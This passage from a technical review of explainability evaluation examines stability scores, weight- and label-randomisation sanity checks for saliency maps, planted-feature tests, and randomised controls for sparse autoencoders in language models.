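Random noise is an inefficient way to find such inputs. Changing each pixel of an example image by up to 0.05 caused the model to misclassify about half of the altered copies, and changes of up to 0.06 caused it to misclassify 85 per cent. The researchers instead trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They used about 1,500 copies of the image they wanted to explain as the real images, so the generator learned to produce close variants of it. Extra terms in its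 training objective control the label and the logit. Each image needs its own generator, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

Kiourti and colleagues set a high limit of $\delta = 5$ in their experiments to cover as many images with the same label as possible. But this makes the condition on the logit much weaker than the definition suggests. If a model is 99.9 per cent confident and the logit of its chosen class falls by 5 while the others stay the same, its confidence drops to about 87 per cent.

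The printed training objective also conflicts with the definition of similarity. It penalises the generator unless the logit falls by at least 5, so an image with an unchanged logit gets a penalty of 5 when it should count as perfectly similar. The published plot shows differences spread across the range below 5, so the formula may be a misprint, or the other training terms may offset it.

### The same ranking for good and bad models

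Kiourti and colleagues tested whether their score depends on the quality of the model by training two networks on each of three datasets, one well and one badly. The badly trained networks were trained on only one or two passes through the data.

| Dataset | Accuracy when well trained | Accuracy when badly trained |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% |

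Kiourti and colleagues' score ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks on each dataset. The rankings changed between networks under an older measure, which compares an input with nearby training examples of the same predicted class. That measure ranked integrated gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR-10 network but fourth for the badly trained one, and Guided Backpropagation fell from third place to last on the X-rays. Kiourti and colleagues conclude that their score measures weaknesses in the explanation method, not in the network.

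The constant ranking may have a simpler explanation. The score is a plain distance, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling the attributions. Suppose one method's scores change from (20, 10) to (19, 10), and another's from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2). The first method's explanation barely changes, while the second's reverses the order of the features. But the distances are 1 and 0.14, so the second method looks seven times as stable. If some methods always produce larger numbers than others, they could rank as less robust for every network, however well it was trained.

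Scale may not fully explain the constant ranking, because the older measure is also a plain distance and its rankings did change. We could test this by scaling every attribution to length 1 and repeating the comparison. Until someone does, the constant ranking is weak evidence that the score has separated the method from the model. It's also unclear whether a good score should always give the same ranking, since a method may really be more stable on one kind of network than on another.

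### The most stable methods were less faithful

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity. They replaced random sets of features with baseline values and measured the correlation between each set's total attribution and the resulting fall in the logit. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust but more faithful. The researchers ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

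Some of this pattern probably comes from the fidelity test, which is based on how much each feature contributed. In the earlier linear model with weights (2, 1), the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the correct contributions, 2 and 3. The gradient gives (2, 1), which puts the features in the wrong order for this test, and SmoothGrad gives the same scores because the slope is constant. SmoothGrad is perfectly stable here, and its poor fidelity comes from the gradient rather than the smoothing.

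For the image networks, the test replaced half of the pixels in each MNIST digit, so it is weak evidence of how well an explanation describes small changes. SmoothGrad's low score shows that a robust method can poorly predict the effect of removing features, but not that making an explanation more robust generally makes it less faithful.

### Checking the explanation against the model's response

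*On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) treats each attribution as a linear approximation of the model near its input, and checks whether the approximations for two similar inputs agree at the midpoint between those inputs. The resulting score, local surrogate stability, is the largest disagreement found, divided by the distance between the inputs.

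Writing out the two stand-ins at the midpoint shows what the score measures. For inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$, attributions $E$ and a logit $f$, it equals

$$\max_{\tilde x}\frac{\left|\tfrac12\big(E(x)+E(\tilde x)\big)\cdot(\tilde x - x)\;-\;\big(f(\tilde x)-f(x)\big)\right|}{\|\tilde x - x\|}.$$

The score is therefore low if the average of the two attributions correctly predicts the change in the logit. It doesn't directly measure how different the attributions are. In the linear model with weights (2, 1), the attributions (102, 1) and (−98, 1) are very different and both wrong, but their average is (2, 1), so the pair gets a perfect score of 0. Such errors are unlikely to cancel for every neighbour, but the example shows that the score is closer to a test of accuracy than of stability.

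Xu-Darme and colleagues tested seven methods on 50 photographs, with 50 slightly altered copies of each. They added Fake-CAM, a nearly constant map that does not depend on the photograph and gives every area except the top left corner a score of 1. Fake-CAM had a perfect local Lipschitz estimate of 0.00, but its score for local surrogate stability, the new measure, was 3.70, the worst of all. The new measure also ranked the seven real methods in the same order as a close relative of infidelity that measures how well each map predicts nearby logits. The rank correlation was 1.00, compared with 0.82 for the Lipschitz estimate. We would expect this from the formula, since both measures test predictions of the logit.

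But Fake-CAM fails mainly because the values it assigns are so large. If it gave every area 0.001 instead of 1, the changes it predicts would be a thousand times smaller. A blank map predicts no change, so its score is the fastest rate at which the logit changes nearby. If the logit hardly changes, a blank map scores very well.

A blank map can score better than a reasonable explanation. For the same linear model at the input (1, 4), the gradient scores 0, a blank map about 2.2 and gradient times input about 3, where lower is better. The gradient times input attribution, (2, 4), correctly gives each feature's contribution to the output, but the score penalises it because those contributions differ from the model's slopes.

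### Plain and adjusted scores on a vision transformer

*There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) reports both scores for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The plain score is the local Lipschitz estimate and the adjusted score is local surrogate stability. Lower is better for both. The paper uses two datasets, MexCulture, which shows Mexican buildings in different architectural styles, and SALICON, which shows everyday scenes. Most of the methods in this table build their maps from the transformer's attention weights. RFEM, which the paper introduces, keeps only unusually high weights, and AttnLRP is a version of LRP for transformers.

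| Method | MexCulture, plain | MexCulture, adjusted | SALICON, plain | SALICON, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFEM | 1.76 | 0.0019 | 1.29 | 0.0020 |
| Attention Rollout | 2.34 | 0.0019 | 1.53 | 0.0026 |
| SAW | 3.79 | 0.0019 | 3.23 | 0.0026 |
| AttnLRP | 6.11 | 0.0021 | 2.71 | 0.0020 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.22 | 0.0050 | 4.17 | 0.0030 |
| Gradient times relevance | 13.51 | 0.0020 | 10.29 | 0.0032 |

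On MexCulture, gradient times relevance has by far the worst plain score, nearly eight times that of RFEM, but the two methods have almost the same adjusted score. This might suggest that the maps from gradient times relevance changed because the model's behaviour did, and that the plain score is unfair to the method. That reading fits Ayyar and colleagues' description of the adjusted score, which they say penalises an explanation for changing when the model's behaviour doesn't.

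The formula doesn't support that conclusion, because two very different maps can score well if their average predicts the logit. The near-tie is also suspicious. All the methods except Grad-CAM score between 0.0019 and 0.0021 on MexCulture, as we would see if the maps contributed little to the calculation and the score mostly reflected how fast the logit changed. Including a blank map in the comparison would test this. On SALICON, gradient times relevance has the worst score in the table on both measures, so the adjustment doesn't improve its ranking there.

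### What can be separated

We can sometimes show that a method is at fault by keeping the model's behaviour fixed. If repeated runs on the same input produce different explanations, the cause is the method's randomness. If two networks compute the same function but get different attributions, the method is responding to how the networks are implemented. With a model simple enough to work through by hand, such as a short decision tree, we can also check whether the explanation changes where it should.

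We can also check a gradient map directly on an ordinary network by changing each feature very slightly, measuring how the output responds, and comparing the result with the map. If two similar inputs receive different maps and both maps match the measurements, then the model's response to the features changed between the inputs, and the method reported it correctly. The same check works for occlusion if we remove features instead.

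We can't use the checks or any stability score to determine whether a slope, or the effect of removing a feature, was what we wanted to know, because that depends on the purpose of the explanation.

It's also hard to tell whether a model reasoned differently about two inputs when its output stayed the same, because its internal values can change without affecting the answer. To find out, researchers would have to alter those values and check whether the output changes, and none of these scores includes that test.

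## Does a stable explanation depend on the model at all?

An edge detector would do well in most stability tests, even though it never uses the model. Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to detect explanation methods that also depend little on the model. Both tests keep the input fixed and replace the model with one that has learned nothing useful. If the saliency map hardly changes, it can't have depended much on what the original model had learned.

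### Scrambling the weights or the labels

The first test compares a trained network's saliency map for an image with the map from a copy whose weights are partly or wholly random. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down, randomising one more layer at each step until no learned weights remain. Independent randomisation randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained, which shows how much the map depends on that layer.

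The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shirt may be labelled "boot", and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of its training images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and it does no better than chance on new ones. They then compared each network's saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanation of a scan stays the same after the shuffle, it didn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

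They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet network whose weights they scrambled in 17 stages, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. They ran the label test only on the smaller networks.

| Method | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks into separate patches |
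| Guided Backpropagation | No visible change, even with all weights random | Map changes but still gives most of the digit positive scores |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Looks similar, but the signs change | Signs change, but the shape of the input remains visible |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their sanity checks, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Explanations from Guided Backpropagation, and from Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly built from it, did not change when they scrambled the model's weights.

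The result for Grad-CAM depends on the measure. Its ImageNet maps stayed about as close to the originals in structural similarity as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and have large areas near zero, so two of them can match over most of the image even if they highlight different regions.

### Integrated gradients and the missing signs

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reached a harsher conclusion in the first version of this work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They reported that explanations from random networks were visually and quantitatively similar to those from trained ones. They compared only absolute values, and even the plain gradient seemed fairly consistent as they randomized the network.

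Sundararajan and Taly replied in defense of integrated gradients, a method they had helped invent. They repeated the MNIST test and found that the correlation was high because the test dropped the attributions' signs and counted black pixels, which get zero attribution in both the trained and the scrambled network. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation between the two networks' attributions fell to zero. When they dropped the signs but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4 as soon as they scrambled the output layer.

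The remaining 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input change, not from the network. The method multiplies each pixel's slope by its change from the baseline, so bright pixels tend to get large scores whatever the slopes are. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same digits by pairs of unrelated random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424.

Gradient times input has the same problem, as a four-pixel image with brightness (0, 0.1, 0.8, 1) shows.

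| | Trained network | Scrambled network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2, −1, 2) | (−2, 1, 2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0.2, −0.8, 2) | (0, 0.1, 1.6, −1) |
| Gradient times input, signs dropped | (0, 0.2, 0.8, 2) | (0, 0.1, 1.6, 1) |

Wherever one gradient is large, the other is small, but the absolute values of the two products have a rank correlation of 0.8. When signs are included, the correlation is −0.8.

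Adebayo and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. In their later paper, the signed correlation for integrated gradients drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomised. But they maintained that the pictures are misleading. The outline of a bird was still recognisable in the integrated gradients map after they scrambled several blocks of Inception v3. They also argued that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that the way people draw these maps needs more work. They suggested showing positive and negative scores separately. When they did so, parts of a handwritten 8 changed from positive to negative as they scrambled the network.

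The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Integrated gradients scores depend on the model's weights, but a heatmap of their absolute values can hide this dependence.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the saliency method rather than how its maps are drawn. They compute gradient times input for every possible label and keep a pixel's score for the chosen label only if it is positive and the highest across all labels, or negative and the lowest. For example, if a pixel scores 0.4 for "3" and 0.6 for "7", its score in the map for "3" is set to zero.

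In a random network, every label is equally likely to win a pixel, so the map becomes almost blank. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, about 2 pixels in 1,000 should keep their scores, not 1 in 1,000 as the paper implies, because a label can win with either the highest or the lowest score. When Gupta and Arora scrambled any layer of VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, the map did go almost blank. But the method passes the test because its rule empties the maps of random networks, which doesn't show that the pixels it keeps in a trained network are the ones that mattered.

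### Why some maps resemble edges

Adebayo and colleagues used a simple network to show how a saliency map can pick out edges even when the network is untrained. The network slides one small filter across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. A pixel's gradient depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, all the ReLUs are in the same state, so all the pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, some ReLUs may switch off, which changes the gradients of nearby pixels.

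A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Suppose the row goes from bright to dark, with values 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, and continues in the same way on both sides. At each position, the filter computes twice the pixel's value minus the value of the pixel to its left. The result is positive everywhere except at the first dark pixel, where it is $2 - 5 = -3$ and the ReLU switches off. The gradient along the row is

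$$(1,\ 1,\ 2,\ -1,\ 1,\ 1).$$

If we replace the weights 2 and −1 with 3 and −2, the gradient becomes $(1, 1, 3, -2, 1, 1)$. The two filters have different weights, but their maps mark the same edge and rank the pixels identically. Neither filter would mark an edge from dark to bright, because no ReLU switches off there. A network with many filters, however, could mark edges in both directions.

This example concerns the gradient, which passed in full-sized networks, so it can't explain why Guided Backpropagation failed. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analyze Guided Backpropagation itself in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They prove that in a random network with one layer of filters, the method's map is approximately a copy of the input, whichever class is being explained.

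The proof relies on two selections. The forward ReLUs keep only the filters that respond positively to a given patch of the image, and Guided Backpropagation also discards every negative signal on the way back. Take the two-pixel patch (1, 0) and four filters, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose that each filter appears twice, once with an output weight of 1 and once with −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to the patch. The ordinary gradient adds each of them once and subtracts it once, for a total of (0, 0). Guided Backpropagation drops the subtractions and gets

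$$(1, 1) + (1, -1) = (2, 0),$$

which is the patch itself, doubled.

In an actual network with random weights, the ordinary gradient doesn't cancel exactly, leaving noise. The output of Guided Backpropagation gets closer to the image as the number of filters increases. Nie and colleagues estimate that a few thousand 3-by-3-pixel colour filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1. They argue that adding more random layers barely changes the result. In a trained network, Guided Backpropagation recovers the image only partially, because the filters no longer point in all directions and some patches activate none of them.

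They also tested a trained network, VGG-16, on a photograph of a tabby cat. The gradient map changed a lot from class to class, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. A map that barely depends on the class can't show why the network chose "tabby" over another label.

### Does the choice of task decide the result?

The tests are based on the assumption that a trained and a random network should have different maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that this may be false for MNIST. The digit is the only object in the image, so highlighting it could be right for both networks. ImageNet photographs often have one large object in the centre too. Similar maps may therefore be due to the task and not the explanation method.

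Yona and Greenfeld express the problem in terms of causes. The task influences both what the trained model learns and which images we explain, so it can distort the apparent effect of the model on the map. To correct for this, they compare maps across several tasks $t$ to which an image $x$ could belong:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big]\,\Pr(t \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random model.

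They then built tasks for which a random network's map should be wrong:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whether a digit was complete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99 per cent accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. It was about 77 per cent accurate.

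In all three cases, Guided Backpropagation gave visibly different maps for the trained and random networks. In the second and third, where the right region was known, the trained network's map highlighted it. With the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map focused on the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures. The plain gradient also produced accurate maps in those two cases. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the tests give no reason to prefer the gradient over Guided Backpropagation.

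This shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. Nie and colleagues' theory allows for this, since it predicts that the method only partly recovers the image once training has changed the filters. But the evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, and it doesn't overturn the original failure. Yona and Greenfeld accept that for ordinary MNIST classification, the Guided Backpropagation maps of trained and random networks are nearly the same. Someone therefore can't tell from such a map whether the network has learned anything.

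Their revised test is also very easy to pass. A method can pass by responding to the model on only one task, because the sum then differs from zero unless differences on other tasks cancel it. Yona and Greenfeld acknowledge that such a test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, and suggest comparing methods on purpose-built tasks with known answers.

### Random noise gets the best score

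Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the common practice of ranking methods higher when similarity drops more in the weight test. Structural similarity is proportional to the covariance between two maps, apart from small constants, and two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero. A method that returned fresh noise each time would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the test favours them over smoother methods.

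A constant explanation passes the stability tests but fails the weight test, and random noise does the opposite. Passing both kinds of test is therefore more informative than passing only one.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure while the scrambling is only partial. They give three reasons:

- **Ignored features:** If the untouched lower layers don't respond to a feature, nothing above them can respond to it either. When Binder and colleagues scrambled VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, the surface of a lake and areas of grass stayed unimportant, as they should have.
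- **Skip connections:** Some networks have connections that carry a signal around a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, scrambling one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a good explanation shouldn't change much.
- **Strong activations:** Units with large activations usually continue to dominate after the weights above them become random.

Binder and colleagues calculate how likely a group of weak activations is to match a group of strong ones under random weights. Suppose every activation in the strong group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's contribution equals or exceeds it is at most

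$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of activations in each group. For two groups of equal size and $K = 10$, this is about 3 per cent. If the weak activations outnumber the strong ones by 100 to 1, it rises to 25 per cent.

These arguments explain why a map might survive the first stages of cascading randomisation, but they depend on the lower layers keeping their learned weights. In Adebayo and colleagues' test, the Guided Backpropagation maps still looked the same when every layer was random, and explaining that result takes the theory of Nie and colleagues.

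Binder and colleagues also found that the weight test and a test of faithfulness rank explanation methods differently. For the faithfulness test, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image and measured how much the network's prediction fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

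However, the blurring may favour Guided Backpropagation. It removes edges and texture but hardly changes uniform areas, so a map that highlights detail could score well whatever the network had learned. Running an edge detector through the same test would show how much of the advantage comes from this. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness tests are imperfect too, and they agree that changing a model's parameters should change its explanation. They think researchers should use the weight test only to decide whether a method passes, not to compare methods that pass.

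### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to make the weight test, or Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT), more reliable. Their first version, Smooth MPRT, reduces the influence of noise by averaging each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing the trained and scrambled networks. They also scramble the network from the bottom up, so that no learned features feed into the random layers.

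Averaging made gradient-based methods look worse and barely affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only a small part of the differences between methods.

The second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the whole network is random:

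$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the explanations before and after scrambling, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of their scores. Entropy is low if most scores fall into one bin of the histogram and high if they spread evenly. Suppose that 70 per cent of the original scores fall into one of four bins and 10 per cent into each of the others. The entropy is 0.94. If the scores spread evenly over the four bins after scrambling, it rises to 1.39, and the result is 0.47. A higher result is better.

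This version handles random noise better, because noise is equally complex before and after scrambling, so the test result is about zero. But a histogram doesn't show where the scores are in the image. If scrambling moves the highlighted area from a dog to the background without changing the spread of scores, the result is also zero, which wrongly suggests that the map doesn't depend on the model.

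The new versions also changed the rankings of explanation methods. Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. No method was best on every dataset and network, and in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below random attributions.

Hedström and colleagues then checked the tests, using a score that is higher when a test ignores minor noise and reacts to disruptive changes. A perfect test would score 1. Across their 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods, the scores average 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original. Each new version scored below the original in 4 of the 16 cases. These small improvements don't justify trusting the new rankings much more than the old ones.

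### Results for text

Most of this evidence comes from images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the weight test on Inception and on BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They compared ordinary integrated gradients with a version that leaves out the final multiplication by the difference between the input and the baseline.

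For images, the multiplication made a large difference. Without it, the maps looked random by the third stage of scrambling, and their structural similarity to the originals was almost half that of the ordinary maps. For text, both versions changed as soon as the scrambling began, and their typical similarity to the originals was close to zero.

A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, and integrated gradients gives every number its own score. Researchers add these scores to get one per word, so 0.5, −0.4 and −0.2 become −0.1. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think positive and negative scores cancel in this sum, which removes most of the pattern carried by the input. The lists also have nothing like the outline of a bird in an image.

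The contrast between images and text may be smaller than it seems, because the main comparison uses structural similarity for images and cosine similarity for text. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues also used rank correlation on the images, the correlation for both versions of integrated gradients fell close to zero after the first layer was scrambled, as it did on text. The main difference may be that a picture's outline stays visible after its scores have changed. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with and without multiplying by the input, which shows how much of a map comes directly from the input.

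### What a failure still shows

If we follow Binder and colleagues' advice and ask only whether the explanation changes, the original failures almost disappear. Hedström and colleagues found that scrambling the network changed the explanations from every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, to some degree, and they count this as a pass for all of them. But "any change at all" is too low a threshold for most purposes, because a developer needs a difference large enough to notice and act on.

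A failure is most informative when the whole network is random and the map still looks the same. A developer who suspects that a training run went wrong couldn't use such a map to check, because it would show the same convincing picture of a dog either way. Even if the dog is the right thing to highlight, the map isn't evidence that the network relied on it, because the map would look the same if the network relied on something else.

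A method that fails in this way on one task may still be useful on another, as the espresso and baboon experiment shows. Failures under partial scrambling are weaker evidence against a method, because the remaining learned layers may justify some of the similarity. A failure on absolute values may also come from the visualization alone. It therefore makes sense, before rejecting a method, to scramble the whole network, keep the signs of the values, and use images for which trained and untrained networks should give different maps.

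### Randomised controls for language models

In much recent work on language models, researchers look for concepts inside the model instead of scoring its input. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's internal activations using only a few of its many thousands of units, called latents. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. To check, they often have a second language model describe a latent from passages that activate it, then test whether the description predicts which other passages activate it.

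Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the weight test to this procedure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the originals.

In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The results overlapped for the largest model, but the trained version of the smallest model had a clearer advantage. Heap and colleagues also tested a control in which they replaced the numbers representing each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared. The descriptions then did little better than chance. The scores therefore depended on consistent patterns in the text but often didn't require a trained model.

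A likely reason is similar to the one for Guided Backpropagation. Text is sparse, since any given passage lacks most words and topics, and a random network can preserve much of that structure. An autoencoder can then find a latent that is easy to describe because it responds to a single word. Heap and colleagues support this idea with small artificial examples but leave open whether it is the main cause.

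The autoencoders' latents did differ between trained and random models, but the standard scores did not reflect this. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to one or a few words. The result may also depend on the data, as it does for saliency maps. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess games in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

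In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. Each latent has a direction, the pattern it adds to the rebuilt activations. In one control, they froze these directions at random values. In another, which they call soft-frozen, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They tested the controls mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model.

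| Test | Fully trained | Best reported control |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores look almost equal, but the soft-frozen control still has considerable room to learn, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. With fully frozen directions, the rebuilding score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. The clearest problem is in predicting a concept from one latent, where even fully frozen directions matched the trained autoencoder in one setting, at 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

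*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning such comparisons into a standard statistical test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which careless statistics seemed to show brain activity in a dead salmon. Researchers would apply an interpretability method to many randomised models and check whether the result for the real model stands out. With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper says that comparing with fully random networks eliminates such false findings, but a test at the 5 per cent level can still let through about one in 20 of them.

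A random network can also be too weak a control. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve equations from physics, compares each network with five untrained ones and at least 15 trained on other equations. A concept counts only if its score is above the 95th percentile for these controls. The networks trained on other equations help separate what a network learned about its own problem from what it would learn from almost any similar problem. The paper also tested shuffling a concept's values across points in space and time, but every concept passed easily because shuffling destroys the smoothness that even an untrained network's outputs have.

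## How far do these tests establish that an explanation is good?

An explanation method can pass both kinds of check and still be wrong. Suppose we take a method that passes and flip all its maps left to right. When we change the image slightly or scramble the network, max-sensitivity, rank correlation and structural similarity are the same as for the original maps, because these measures compare two maps and flipping both makes no difference. But if the original map highlights a dog on the left of a photograph, the flipped map highlights whatever is on the right. To catch this error, we have to compare the map with something other than a second map, such as the model's behaviour or a feature we know the model uses.

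Stability isn't always necessary either. For a function that returns the larger of two inputs, the correct gradient jumps where the inputs are equal. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that some explanations have to jump to be useful. They study recourse, which means telling people what to change to get a different decision. Suppose a model rejects every input between −1 and 1, and an applicant can change theirs by at most 1. At 0.1, only raising the input works, because lowering it reaches −0.9 at best. At −0.1, only lowering it works. A score that shows which way to move must be positive just above zero and negative just below it. If the score changed gradually, it would be zero at 0 and give no advice there, although moving either way would work. Fokkema and colleagues suggest that an explanation could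 contain several attributions instead.

An explanation needs to depend on the model only if we want to use it to learn about the model. An edge detector, which ignores the model, could help someone crop photographs around their main subject, but it could not show why a model refused a loan. Even when we do want to learn about the model, two different models should get the same explanation if they use the same evidence. For example, if two networks both recognise wolves by the snow, their saliency maps should match.

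### Can the methods find a planted feature?

A more direct test is to train a model on data with a planted clue and check whether the explanation highlights it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in their training images against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network told the two backgrounds apart with 97 per cent accuracy when the picture contained no animal, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

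One test used structural similarity to compare each method's maps with two reference maps. The ideal map assigns all importance to the background and none to the animal. The weighted map is the method's own map for the background alone, with the area where the animal would be blanked out.

| Method | Original weight test | Similarity to ideal map | Similarity to weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | passes | 0.62 | 0.83 |
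| Integrated gradients | passes if we keep the signs | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Guided Backpropagation | fails | 0.58 | 0.82 |

All 15 methods in the study scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the weighted map, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can detect a planted background. Guided Backpropagation, which fails the weight test, did almost as well as the gradient, so a method can fail that test and still find the background.

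The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because comparing a method's map with the weighted map largely compares the method with itself. An edge detector would produce nearly the same map of the bamboo with or without a dog in front of it, so it would score well without using the network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, scored highest against the weighted map (0.98) but only 0.075 against the ideal map.

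Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also doubt that the ideal map was correct. They found that a network trained on the same data could also classify the animals without the backgrounds, so it may have used both the animals and the backgrounds. A background with a dog-shaped hole in it can also reveal the animal. They make a similar objection to the earlier benchmark in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), where Yang found that some methods are more likely than others to highlight unimportant features.

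In their own experiment, only an alteration to the image predicts the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, gave each photograph a random label, and altered those with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network that ignores the alteration can only guess, so one with more than 95 per cent accuracy must rely on it. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 were that accurate.

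For each map, Zhou and colleagues added up the absolute scores in the region where the alteration could appear and divided by the total for the whole image. They expected a share close to 100 per cent. None of the five methods they tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40 per cent of the image, its average share was 69 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. Pixels inside the region therefore had an average absolute score about 3.3 times that of pixels outside. The gradient and Grad-CAM had passed the original randomisation tests, so passing those didn't guarantee success on this test.

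The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, although its absence predicted the label just as well. SHAP also revealed conspicuous watermarks more easily than faint ones, which developers are most likely to need help finding.

However, a share close to 100 per cent is hard to reach. If the region covers 5 per cent of an image and each pixel inside it scores ten times as much as each pixel outside, a viewer would easily see the region, but its share would be only 34 per cent. The gradient can also be non-zero at pixels that the network responds to slightly without changing its answer. Those scores count against the gradient in this test, even though they describe the network correctly.

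In a similar test, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. But the articles received only 8.6 per cent of its attention weight, barely more than their 7.9 per cent share of the words.

Mislabelled training examples were harder to find than planted backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10 per cent of the labels in their bird and dog data. For each method, they compared a training image's map from a network trained with the correct label to its map from a network trained with the wrong one. The structural similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps would be little help in finding such errors.

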